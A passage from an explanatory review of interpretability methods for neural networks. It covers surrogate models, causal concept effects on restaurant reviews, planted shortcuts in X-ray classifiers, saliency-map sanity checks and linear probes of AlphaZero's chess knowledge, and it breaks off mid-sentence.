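Random guessing among the 36 classes would give about 3% accuracy. Random errors in the labels mostly cancel out during training, while systematic ones, such as labelling every patch of water "boat", distort the concept. The second row is relevant to the skin models, whose concept examples came from a different collection than the lesions they classify. Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest training a classifier to tell the two collections apart. The more easily it does so, the less an analyst should trust the concept scores. This check requires no concept labels for the new images.

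### Rudin's argument against surrogates

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should not explain opaque models with surrogates at all when the stakes are high. They should use interpretable models from the start. The argument has five premises:

1. If a surrogate were completely faithful to the network, the network would be unnecessary, because people could use the surrogate instead.
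2. If it is not completely faithful, it is wrong for some inputs. With 90% agreement, it is wrong for one in ten.
3. Users cannot know which explanations are wrong, so they cannot trust the explanations or the network.
4. A surrogate can give almost the same outputs as the network but use different features.
5. An interpretable model is often just as accurate, especially when the data consist of meaningful features.

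Rudin illustrates the fourth premise with COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that the model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so the linear model could have depended on race even if COMPAS did not use race. For the fifth premise, Rudin cites a model that predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS using three rules about age and past crimes.

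The second premise can be worse than the percentage suggests, because the errors may be concentrated in a rare class. Suppose a network labels 50 of 1,000 lesions as melanoma, and a surrogate agrees with it on 950 lesions:

| | Surrogate: melanoma | Surrogate: mole | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network: melanoma | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| Network: mole | 10 | 940 | 98.9% |

The overall agreement is 95%, but the surrogate contradicts the network on four of every five melanomas. Cohen's kappa is only about 0.26.

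A surrogate's errors can also be concentrated in one group of people. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) fitted four kinds of surrogate to models that predict income, law exam results, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. Fidelity differed by up to 7% between groups defined by sex or race, and for disadvantaged groups it was up to 21% below the average. Giving these groups more weight in training reduced the gaps but did not always close them.

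### Replies to Rudin

Even a perfectly faithful surrogate may be unable to replace the network, because it may need different inputs. For example, a network that classifies skin lesions needs only a photograph, but a surrogate based on the ABCD rule may need a dermatologist to score the lesion, in which case it could not replace the network in a phone app. A local surrogate cannot replace the network either, because it is valid only near one input, and the analyst must run the network again to fit a surrogate for the next one. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that local explanations complement an understanding of the whole model and can reveal details that a global account misses.

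The third premise is too strong for labels. Anyone who can run both models can see where they disagree, and the system can withhold the explanation there. Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2023) build this into their method in *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models*. They train an interpretable model to imitate the network on the cases that suit it, then another on the remaining cases, and so on. Each model explains its predictions with logical rules about concepts. They stop when the rules cover at least 90% of the cases or the network for the remaining cases becomes too inaccurate, and they leave those remaining cases unexplained.

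Some defenders of surrogates accept that they are partly wrong. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, compare surrogates to idealised models in science, which aid understanding even though they are literally false. They cite a study in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input. They also argue that explanations can help doctors justify decisions made with AI, if doctors combine them with information about the system's design and reliability. The comparison with science is limited because doctors, unlike a physicist who ignores friction, do not know what a surrogate has left out unless someone has measured its errors.

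None of these replies answers the fourth premise. If a surrogate agreed with the network on every possible input, the two could not depend on different inputs, because changing any input would affect both outputs in the same way. But analysts can measure agreement only on a sample, usually of realistic cases in which features are correlated. Unless the sample also includes cases that break these correlations, as LIME's altered inputs can, Rudin's term "summaries of predictions" is more accurate than "explanations". Such summaries can still suggest which features to test with an intervention.

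### Is a transition matrix a surrogate?

*Toward explainable deep learning in healthcare through transition matrix and user-friendly features* uses the transition matrix T and the experts' ranges for each feature to assign a class to every heartbeat, and these classes agree with the network's with a kappa of 0.89. The method resembles a surrogate, and Barmak and colleagues themselves compare it to curve fitting. It is also open to the objection made against surrogates, that an explanation that matches the network imperfectly must be wrong somewhere.

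A surrogate is trained to reproduce the network's outputs, whereas T is fitted to the experts' measurements by least squares, and the ranges come from clinical guidelines. The fitting does not aim to make the resulting classes match the network's, so any agreement between them is a finding.

If the network's final weights were replaced so that it called every beat normal, a surrogate fitted to the new outputs would also call every beat normal. T and the experts' ranges would stay the same, so the method would still classify some beats as premature ventricular contractions. As described, then, the method is not a surrogate and is closer to a post-hoc concept bottleneck model with a fixed rule, like the one in the Elements test. The fixed rule is an advantage because, unlike a learned classifier, it cannot compensate for meaningless feature estimates.

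Whether the method is a surrogate depends on how the team chose the thresholds that turn the estimated features into yes or no, which is missing from the published description. If the team fixed the thresholds in advance, the agreement with the network is a real test of the explanation. If they chose the thresholds that gave the highest kappa with the network, they fitted part of the explanation to the network's outputs, and the method becomes a surrogate with very few adjustable parameters.

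On either reading, the explanation may provide little information about the network. According to *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025), much of the literature assumes that an explanation should provide information about the model beyond its prediction. The estimated features provide no such information if the activations contain only the diagnosis.

### Trying the expert features alone

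Before fitting a surrogate or a transition matrix, an analyst should train a simple model, such as a logistic regression or a small decision tree, on the measured expert features alone. This takes little work once the measurements exist, and it does not require the activations.

Training the simple model on the true diagnoses tests Rudin's fifth premise. If the simple model is as accurate as the network, the network may be unnecessary. If it is much less accurate, the network probably uses information that the features lack, combines the features in a more complicated way, or avoids errors made in measuring them.

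Training the same simple model on the network's labels shows how faithfully the features can reproduce those labels without the activations. For the heartbeats, the team could also have applied the experts' rules directly to the measured P waves, QRS complexes and pauses. If that gave a kappa of about 0.89 with the network, the agreement obtained through T would not be evidence that T had extracted anything from the activations.

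*Robustness and sex differences in skin cancer detection* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2025) reports results for both kinds of model on 1,179 skin lesions in patients' smartphone photographs from Brazil. The task was to tell cancerous lesions from harmless ones. The logistic regression used ten measurements, including asymmetry, border compactness, several colour statistics and the number of blue-white pixels, while the convolutional network, a ResNet-50, used the photographs.

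| | Logistic regression | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, women | 68.2% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy, men | 68.4% | 68.7% |
| AUROC, women | 0.745 | 0.716 |
| AUROC, men | 0.727 | 0.758 |

Overall, the regression on ten measurements and the network did about equally well, but this does not show that a network can do no better than the measurements. Pedersen and colleagues were studying robustness to the proportion of women in the training data and did not set out to compare the models. They tuned the regression but lacked the computing power to tune the network, and neither model matched the best published results. The regression also required people to outline the lesions by hand.

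The network was significantly more accurate for men than for women, while the regression showed no significant difference. This could mean that the two models rely on different information. But the network's 50 training runs were evaluated on only two test sets of 104 patients each, so the runs were not independent, and the difference in accuracy between men and women may be specific to those patients.

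Similar accuracy also does not show that the regression explains the network, because the two may be wrong about different lesions. Pedersen and colleagues would have to compare the two models' predictions lesion by lesion to find out whether the ten measurements account for the network's decisions, and their published averages do not allow this.

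## Restaurant reviews and flawed X-ray classifiers: explanations checked against a known answer

Nobody knows for certain which properties of a lesion a skin cancer network uses, so nobody can say whether an explanation of it is correct. To get a known answer to check explanations against, researchers can either prepare pairs of inputs that differ in one concept and record how the network's output changes, or train a network to rely on a signal they planted in the data.

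### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the causal concept effect as the average difference that the presence of a concept makes to a network's output, with everything else left the same:

CaCE(C, f) = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

Here f(I) is the output for image I, and E is the average over images. do(C = 1) means that someone puts the concept into the image. Without the two "do" terms, the formula would compare images that happen to show the concept with images that don't, and any confounder would affect the result.

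Suppose a network tells horizontal bars from vertical ones. The data contain 100 of each. Of the horizontal bars, 90 are red and 10 are green, and of the vertical bars, 10 are red and 90 are green. The network ignores colour and outputs 0.95 for every vertical bar and 0.05 for every horizontal one. Its average outputs are:

- green bars: 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86
- red bars: 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.14

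If we recolour each bar and run the network again, no output changes, so the causal concept effect of colour is zero, even though the difference of 0.72 suggests that colour matters a great deal. Comparing red and green bars of the same orientation would also give zero, because orientation is the only confounder here. The conditional dependence test for skin lesions controls for confounders in the same way.

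Goyal and colleagues trained real networks on such bars. With the 90/10 split, the network learned to ignore colour and the true effect was zero, yet TCAV gave colour a score of 1.0. They also tried other splits:

| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | True effect | Difference in averages | TCAV | Estimate from generated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.02 |
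| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.44 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.49 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.59 |

TCAV's neutral value is 0.5 rather than zero, so its scores are not on the same scale as the others, but it gave 1.0 both when colour had no effect and when the effect was 0.58. Most of the red examples show horizontal bars, so the concept vector for "red" probably points partly towards "horizontal". This partial alignment is enough to produce a score of 1.0, as in the toy network with correlated activations.

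The last column comes from a method for images that cannot be recoloured directly. It uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. Goyal and colleagues also gave the network a label for the concept, so decoding the same code once with "red" and once with "green" produces two images that should differ only in colour. However, the autoencoder learns from the same biased data and may change the orientation too. A variant that started from real images instead of random codes estimated an effect of 0.04, when the true value was 0.39.

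Goyal and colleagues therefore recommend two checks, which would also suit other explanation methods. A label assigned at random should have almost no effect, and the class itself should have a large effect. On coloured digits, the effect was 0.003 for the random label and 0.152 for the class, out of a maximum of 0.2. Failing either check suggests that an estimate is badly wrong, though passing both does not prove that it is right.

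An average can also hide opposite effects. If hair in the picture raised the melanoma score by 0.3 for pale lesions and lowered it by 0.3 for dark ones, the causal concept effect over equal numbers of both would be zero. Comparing individual pairs would reveal both effects.

### Restaurant reviews with one aspect changed

With text, people can make the changes by hand. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) started from 2,299 reviews on the restaurant booking site OpenTable. Crowdworkers rewrote them so that one of four aspects (food, service, ambiance or noise) became positive, became negative or was no longer mentioned, while everything else stayed the same. For example, a review that praises the lobster and complains about the waiter might be rewritten to criticize the lobster but keep the complaint about the waiter. The originals and rewrites together came to 15,089 texts.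 Five people labelled the aspects of each text, and five people gave it an overall rating from one to five stars. For 99% of the edits, the majority label matched the intended change.

The same change to a review can affect human raters and a network differently. Changing what a review said about the food from negative to positive raised the human ratings by 1.84 stars on average, and it raised the predictions of BERT, a language model trained to predict those ratings, by 1.90. The same change for service raised the human ratings by 0.98 stars and BERT's predictions by 1.42. An explanation that only described how much service matters to people would therefore understate how much it affects BERT's output.

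For each pair of texts, the known answer is the change in the network's output, a list of five probabilities. An explanation method has to predict this change without seeing the edited text. Its error is the distance between the predicted and the actual change, averaged over all pairs. Abraham and colleagues use three distances. Suppose, with only three ratings, that an edit changes the probabilities by (0.5, 0, −0.5) and the explanation predicts (0.25, 0, −0.25):

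- The cosine distance compares only directions. It is 0 here, because the direction is right.
- The norm difference compares only sizes. It is 0.71 − 0.35 ≈ 0.35.
- The L2 distance is the length of the difference between the two lists, and reflects both direction and size. It is also about 0.35.

They compared seven methods:

- Matching finds another real review whose labels are the same as those the edited text should have, and subtracts the network's outputs for the two reviews. Separate classifiers supply the labels.
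- The difference in averages is the comparison that failed for the coloured bars.
- S-Learner fits a logistic regression that predicts the network's output from the labels of all four aspects, then changes one label.
- TCAV, in an adapted form, supplies the raw sensitivity scores for each rating instead of the share that are positive.
- ConceptSHAP divides the prediction among the concepts using Shapley values.
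- INLP repeatedly removes from the activations whatever a linear probe can use to detect the concept.
- CausaLM trains a second version of the network whose activations lack the concept.

The table shows the errors for BERT, with random guesses for comparison. Lower is better.

| Method | Cosine | Norm difference | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| S-Learner | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
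| INLP | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Difference in averages | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| CausaLM | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| TCAV | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.11 | 0.56 | 1.25 |
| Random guesses | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |

Abraham and colleagues included matching only as a simple baseline, but it was among the best methods on direction and had the lowest error on size. INLP did well on direction, but on GPT-2, another language model, it did no better than chance.

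S-Learner, a surrogate model fitted to expert features, had the lowest L2 error for all four networks in the study. It predicted the effect of interventions fairly well here, despite Rudin's warning that a surrogate may depend on different features from the network's. But the reviews are a favourable case, because four aspects probably account for most of a diner's verdict and the regression received all four, so it could separate the effect of food from that of service. A surrogate for a skin lesion network would lack any property that nobody had measured.

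TCAV receives the concept but not the direction of the edit, which could explain its cosine distance of 1.00. If it gives about the same answer for "food gets better" and "food gets worse", and the true changes are opposite, the two cosine distances are 1 − cos θ and 1 + cos θ, which average 1. The result may therefore show that TCAV cannot answer this question, rather than that its concept vectors are meaningless. Its large error on size is also unsurprising, because a rewritten review is not a small step.

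### Edits written by language models

Paying people to rewrite thousands of reviews is expensive. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023) instead uses a large language model to change one concept in a text while keeping that concept's confounders unchanged. The resulting change in the network's output is the explanation. On the restaurant reviews, this method worked better than matching.

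*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result on a new benchmark, in which a language model also writes the reference texts. The benchmark starts from a causal graph with equations for how each concept depends on others. In job applications, for instance, gender influences education and work experience, which influence the applicant's quality. The equations produce a set of concept values, and GPT-4o writes a text that fits them, using a fixed outline and an invented persona. To create the counterpart, Toker and colleagues change one concept, recalculate everything that depends on it, and have GPT-4o rewrite the text with the same outline and persona. The benchmark has about 3,200 pairs, covering job applications, interviews with nurses about workplace violence, and patients' descriptions of symptoms.

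The researchers explained five language models, three of which they had trained for the tasks. The error in the table is the average of the restaurant benchmark's three distance measures. The second measure is how often an explanation correctly orders the effects of two changes; guessing would score about 0.5.

| Method | Error | Right order |
|---|---|---|
| Matching by a trained network's activations | 0.34 | 0.74 |
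| Matching by predicted concepts | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching by general sentence similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Edits by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erasing the concept from the activations (symptoms only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating how a person would edit a short review, and that this helped when people wrote the reference edits. In the new benchmark, an edit also has to change everything that depends on the concept. Matching has an advantage here because its candidates come from the same process as the reference texts. The best version of matching also searches with a network trained for the same task, and its error was much lower when explaining the trained model DeBERTa (0.16) than when explaining GPT-4o (0.48).

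The benchmark measures the total effect of changing a concept, including any effect through other concepts that change with it. For example, changing an applicant's gender may also change their education in the rewritten application. The reference effect of gender can then be above zero even for a network that uses only the education section. This total effect matters to someone studying discrimination, but finding out which concepts the network itself uses requires edits like those in the restaurant reviews, which keep the other concepts fixed.

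Toker and colleagues also conclude that GPT-4o responds unusually little to demographic concepts, probably because of training meant to reduce bias. Their results for job applications are consistent with this, but in the nurse interviews GPT-4o responded more strongly to race than the other models did. Its score was 0.72, while the true effect in the data was 0.48.

When a language model edits a text to change one feature, it may also change other properties of the text. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) show in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* that simple comparisons of such texts therefore give strongly biased estimates of the feature's effect. They reduce the bias by subtracting what the other properties predict.

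### Planting a flaw in an X-ray classifier

The other design starts from a network with a known fault. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, used three tasks: estimating a child's stage of bone development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and recognising ten dog breeds. They planted a signal (a small hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background) in the training images of one class, such as the hands of children before puberty.

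They then confirmed the fault by adding the signal to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They called a network flawed if more than 85% of these images switched to the planted class, and clean if fewer than 10% switched for any signal and any class.

They tested four kinds of saliency map: the plain gradient; SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image; integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a black image to the real one; and guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it traces the gradient back through the network. They compared maps by structural similarity, treating 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The values below are for hand X-rays.

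| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed network's map and the tag's true position | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Clean network's map and the tag's true position | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Flawed and clean networks' maps, images without the tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Flawed network's map and the blurred area | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

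If the tester suspects that the network uses the tag and checks an image that has one, every map highlights it. But the maps highlight the tag almost as much when the network doesn't use it. For dog breeds, the plain gradient matched the tag's position better for the clean network (0.76) than for the flawed one (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it. The maps mostly missed the blur, even when the tester knew about it.

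When Adebayo and colleagues tested the tag or the stripes as concepts, TCAV detected that the flawed network relied on them, but it did not detect reliance on the blur. They report that TCAV gave fewer false alarms than the maps, but the statistical test behind this claim is hard to interpret. It showed no significant difference between the clean and flawed networks on images with the signal, and the paper defines high similarity on such images as a high risk of false alarms.

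The weaknesses of concept vectors described earlier also apply here. *Probing the Probes* (2025) finds that even highly accurate concept vectors often rely on features that merely occur alongside the concept, and *ICON decomposition* (2026) still lists instability and correlated concepts among the method's problems.

The third family of methods identifies training images instead of features. Influence functions estimate how much the error on a test image would change if the network had trained without a particular image, and rank the training images by that estimate. For all three planted signals, including the blur, more of the top-ranked training images contained the signal when the test image did. Adebayo and colleagues computed these rankings from a linear surrogate instead of the network itself. The surrogate's outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the network's.

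### When nobody suspects the flaw

In all these cases, the tester had to pick the right concept or an image containing the signal to detect the fault. When the tester did not know the signal, none of the three families of methods reliably revealed the fault. TCAV scores for six regions of the hand and wrist that radiologists inspect did not differ significantly between flawed and clean networks, so testing only medically sensible concepts would have missed the fault. Training-example rankings for ordinary test images did not reveal it either.

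The evidence on saliency maps is less clear. For images without the tag, three of the four kinds of map differed between the flawed and clean networks, with similarities of only 0.35 to 0.39. But maps from two clean networks trained from different random weights might differ just as much, and the published results do not include this comparison. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also compares explanations from networks with and without a planted signal, and argues that some explanations may help detect unknown signals. In practice, a tester usually has only one network, so a difference from a clean one is of little use.

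Methods that find concepts automatically do not require the tester to suspect a particular signal, but they can also miss it. Adebayo and colleagues tried one that cuts images into segments and treats groups of similar segments as concepts. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they tested, and it did not work for the stripes or the blur.

They also asked 200 people to judge dog breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine learning model before. Each participant saw either one kind of explanation or only the predictions, and rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some had been warned about possible planted signals. The table gives the median ratings.

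| | Clean, no warning | Clean, warning | Flawed, no warning | Flawed, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the flawed classifier. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective without a warning. That is true if the aim is to reject the classifier. But among participants without a warning, those who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the flawed classifier a median rating one point lower than the clean one, while those who saw only predictions rated both the same. Training examples made people equally hesitant about both. A one-point difference between medians is a rough measure, and participants who received a warning but no explanation preferred the flawed classifier.

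Real shortcuts can be as hard to see as the blur. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists chest drains and left-right markers in X-rays, surgical markings on skin, and the make of the scanner as shortcuts, and notes that networks can also use cues people cannot see. An auditor could choose chest drains as a concept, but would struggle to collect examples of a cue they cannot see.

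Looking at a network's mistakes can help reveal a planted signal. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned from pictures of sheep with a red square in one corner, and then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. Grad-CAM, a map that combines a late layer's channels according to their gradients, could not show the square in a misclassified test image because that image had no square. But the training images that most influenced the same mistake were sheep with the square, and saliency maps of those images highlighted it. A training-example method thus revealed a planted signal from an ordinary test image, which had not happened for Adebayo and colleagues. The results may differ because the experimenters here looked at a mistake caused by the missing signal.

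A broad list of concepts can also reveal an unexpected shortcut. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) ranked many concepts by their importance to a model that sorts chest X-rays into normal and abnormal. One of the top concepts was "wiring", which responded to pacemaker wires and ECG leads. Nobody had planted this signal, so there is no known answer to confirm that the model relied on it. Adding or removing the wires in the images could test this, much as the altered skin images tested what changes a malignancy score. *RoentMod* (2025) edits real chest X-rays for this kind of test, and its results indicate that leading diagnostic models may use shortcuts.

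### A watermark that always stands out

False alarms from saliency maps are the subject of a larger experiment by Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 4,800 pictures of each, and added a translucent watermark in three ways:

- In the first version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark, so it helped to identify dogs.
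- In the second, half of each class had it, so it was no help.
- In the third, no training picture had it.

The first network did rely on the watermark. Its AUROC was 0.92 on similar pictures but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes. The second network scored about 0.89 on both kinds of test.

Clark and colleagues then computed maps with five methods, including integrated gradients. For all three networks, a pixel in the watermarked area got about twice the average importance when the watermark was present, and about the average when it was absent. The presence of the watermark accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in this measure, depending on the method. Whether the network was trained on the first or second version of the data accounted for only 2% to 3%. A simple edge detector, which does not use the network, highlighted the watermark similarly.

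The maps also depended on how the computer stored colours. Normally a bright pixel has a high value. When Clark and colleagues reversed this and retrained the networks, accuracy stayed about the same, but two of the methods now gave the watermarked area less importance than before instead of more. Integrated gradients did the same for the networks whose training images included watermarks. The pictures looked identical, so the maps had partly reflected the pixel values themselves.

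Clark and colleagues conclude that these maps mostly reflect what stands out in an image rather than what the network has learned. This may go slightly too far, because a feature can affect the output even if it is useless for the task. The network trained without watermarks had an AUROC of 0.90 on clean pictures and 0.85 on the 80/20 pictures, so the watermark did influence its scores, and a map that highlighted it was not entirely wrong about this network. They also ignored the sign of each importance value, which an earlier experiment found to be the part that depends most on the network's weights. Still, someone checking the usual maps for shortcuts would have seen the same bright watermark in every case.

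### Checking maps against a random network

The earlier experiment is by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. It does not need a planted signal or a known answer. If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when the learning is destroyed, and there are two ways to destroy it:

1. Replace the trained weights with random ones, starting with the last layer and working back to the first, and compute the map again after each step.
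2. Shuffle the labels of the training data and train a new network until it has memorised them, with over 95% accuracy on the training images. Then compare its maps with those of the properly trained network.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector. This fits the later X-ray results, in which guided backpropagation's maps matched the tag's position best but were also the most similar between clean and flawed networks.

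After randomisation, the integrated gradients maps still showed the outline of the bird in the photograph, but the signs of their values no longer matched those in the original map. A related method, which multiplies each pixel by its gradient, illustrates why the outline remained. In an image of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so their product is zero whatever the gradient is. The map therefore shows the shape of the digit whether the network is trained or random.

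*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that passing the check is necessary but not sufficient to validate a method. A method that used the network's weights to draw a meaningless pattern of dots would pass. The check can also be too strict if only the last layers are random. The earlier layers still respond to the same edges and shapes, so a correct map of the damaged network might resemble the original map. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), which applies the check to a newer kind of map, also notes that the check has known shortcomings.

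Recent results vary between networks. *FedXCrop* (2026) tested a network that recognises crop diseases, using 40 pictures of apple leaves. When only the final classifier was randomised, the rank correlation between the maps from before and after was 0.39 for Grad-CAM and 0.75 for SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad's correlation rose to 0.81 when the last block of features was randomised as well, and fell to 0.32 or lower only when earlier layers were randomised too. Much of a SmoothGrad map therefore reflected the leaf rather than what the classifier had learned about disease. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) finds that integrated gradients does fairly well in a weather forecasting network, despite its poor record with photographs, but that test randomised all the weights at once, which is easier to pass than randomising only the last layer.

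### Newer networks and newer maps

Researchers designed most of these maps for convolutional networks. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, compared 13 methods on eight networks and found that rankings from convolutional networks do not reliably carry over to vision transformers. Grad-CAM and a close relative had the best scores for highlighting the right object on most networks, but did poorly on transformers with a simplified form of attention. Even the good scores were misleading, because they measured only whether the highlighted area lay inside a box around the object. A stricter comparison with the object's exact outline showed that the maps were often inaccurate.

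*HiLRP* (2026) similarly reports that each of 14 earlier methods failed on at least one family among the ten networks tested, and that some could not run at all on certain designs. The paper proposes a new method that works across the families, but this part of its evidence measures whether the map's highest point falls on the labelled object. A method could pass this test by always highlighting the most prominent object, even if the network had recognised a boat by the water around it.

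A more direct measure, faithfulness correlation, tests whether hiding the parts of an image that the map marks as important lowers the output more than hiding other parts does. It hardly distinguishes good maps from bad ones on modern transformers because, according to *HiLRP*, these networks cope so well with missing patches that their output barely changes, whichever part is hidden. Nishankar and colleagues also found that the measure does little to show which method is better. Newer maps run on more kinds of network, but none of these results shows that they would have avoided the false alarms over the tag or the watermark.

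The random-network check extends to methods other than maps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes using it as a statistical test for any explanation. The analyst applies the method to the trained network and to B randomised copies and counts how many copies give an equally good result. If none does, the p-value is 1/(B + 1), or about 0.048 with 20 copies and 0.0099 with 100.

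For the heartbeat network, this would mean randomising the weights 100 times, fitting a new transition matrix each time, and estimating the QRS features of beats from new patients. Random layers can preserve much of their input, so some of these matrices might estimate the features quite well. If they did as well as the trained network's matrix, the QRS estimates would reflect what was already in the trace, not what the network had learned about premature contractions. If the trained network's matrix did clearly better, the network would have learned to encode the QRS complex, though it might not use that information in its predictions.

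## Chess: when the experts' vocabulary does not cover what the network knows

Nearly all the networks described so far learned from examples people had labelled, so they unsurprisingly encode some of the properties people use. DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero instead learned entirely by playing against itself. It plays better than any person, so it may also have learned things that chess players have no words for, which a list of expert features would leave out.

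### Looking for chess theory in AlphaZero

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each possible move and a value between −1 and 1 for the expected result. The search uses these outputs to explore continuations. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) studies only the network, which is a chain of 20 blocks of layers. Each block produces 16,384 activations, 256 for each of the 64 squares.

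Chess suits this kind of study because programmers have already turned much of its theory into formulas. Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, scores a position by combining terms for material (the value of the pieces), mobility, king safety, threats and so on. McGrath and colleagues used these terms and the total score as concepts, and programmed another 116, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen.

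For each concept, they fitted a separate linear probe to each block at many stages of training, from the random starting weights to one million training steps. The probe's weights w minimise

(1/N) · Σ (w·aₙ + b − cₙ)² + λ · Σ |wᵢ|

where aₙ is the vector of activations for position n and cₙ is the concept's value. The second term penalises large weights and sets most of them to exactly zero. For yes-or-no concepts, a further function turns the probe's output into a probability. The probes learned from up to 100,000 positions from human games, and 30,000 other positions served as the test. Numerical concepts received an r², the share of variation that the probe explains. For yes-or-no concepts, McGrath and colleagues rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0, which means that 90% correct answers score 0.8.

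Before about 32,000 training steps, many of the concepts were hard to read anywhere in the network, but probe scores then rose quickly. From 64,000 steps onwards, the probe for Stockfish's total score had an r² above 0.75 after ten blocks, according to a longer preprint by McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021). Most probe scores rose over the first ten blocks and then levelled off or fell, but whether the opponent threatened checkmate on the next move became easier to read all the way through the network. The network therefore seems to compute some consequences one move ahead without help from the search. A second AlphaZero, trained from different random weights, gave similar results.

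Other concepts were hard to read. Many concerned pawns, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop, and a few had scores near zero everywhere. The probes also did relatively badly at predicting Stockfish's score for threats. But a low score does not show that the network lacks the concept. The penalty limits the probe to a few activations, which is a handicap if the information is spread across many squares, as it probably is for pawns. Stockfish's threat score also depends on how much weight it gives each threat, and AlphaZero's network may weigh threats differently. The probes read specific threats, such as the capture of a queen, much more accurately.

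The scores for threats and the difference in piece counts peaked in an early block of the trained network and then dropped sharply. Later blocks may use this information and then discard it, or they may encode it nonlinearly. An analyst who probed only the last layer, as in the heartbeat study, could have concluded that the network never computes these concepts.

The probes' errors also revealed a difference between an expert concept and the network's otherwise similar evaluation. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions with the largest errors for Stockfish's total score. In all 12 cases where the probe was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen, often halfway through an exchange of pieces. Their explanation is that Stockfish's formula can ignore such a capture because its search continues until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway, so its network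 has to allow for the capture.

### What the controls rule out

The board position determines the value of every concept, so the network cannot add information about a concept. It can only put the existing information into a form that a linear probe can use. A high probe score might therefore mean that the network learned to compute the concept during training, or that the probe could have computed it from almost any representation of the board.

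For example, suppose that a rook and an enemy queen each stand on the a-file or the h-file, with nothing between them if they share a file. Let r and q be 0 for the a-file and 1 for the h-file. The rook attacks the queen if r = q. If all four combinations are equally common, no linear formula in r and q predicts the attack better than a constant guess. But if a layer contains a neuron with the activation max(0, r + q − 1), a linear probe can compute

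attack = 1 − r − q + 2 · max(0, r + q − 1)

which is correct in all four cases. Training could have produced this neuron, but it could also exist by chance in a layer with thousands of random weights.

McGrath and colleagues therefore also fitted probes to the raw input and to the untrained network. If a probe succeeds on the raw input, the concept was already easy to read there, as with the number of pieces each player has. Success on the untrained network may come from the size and layout of its layers. For many concepts both scores were low, so the later rise in scores must come from training.

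A third control used random numbers in place of concept values and scored zero everywhere. This result adds little, because no probe can predict fresh random numbers for positions it was not fitted to. The control is mainly a check for leaks between the training and test positions.

McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that none of these controls rules out a confounder. Interventions are also difficult in chess, because changing one concept can change another. For example, if a rook attacks a queen that stands directly in front of its own king, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check.

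The probes also leave open whether the network uses what it encodes. To relate the concepts to its output, McGrath and colleagues fitted a second model,

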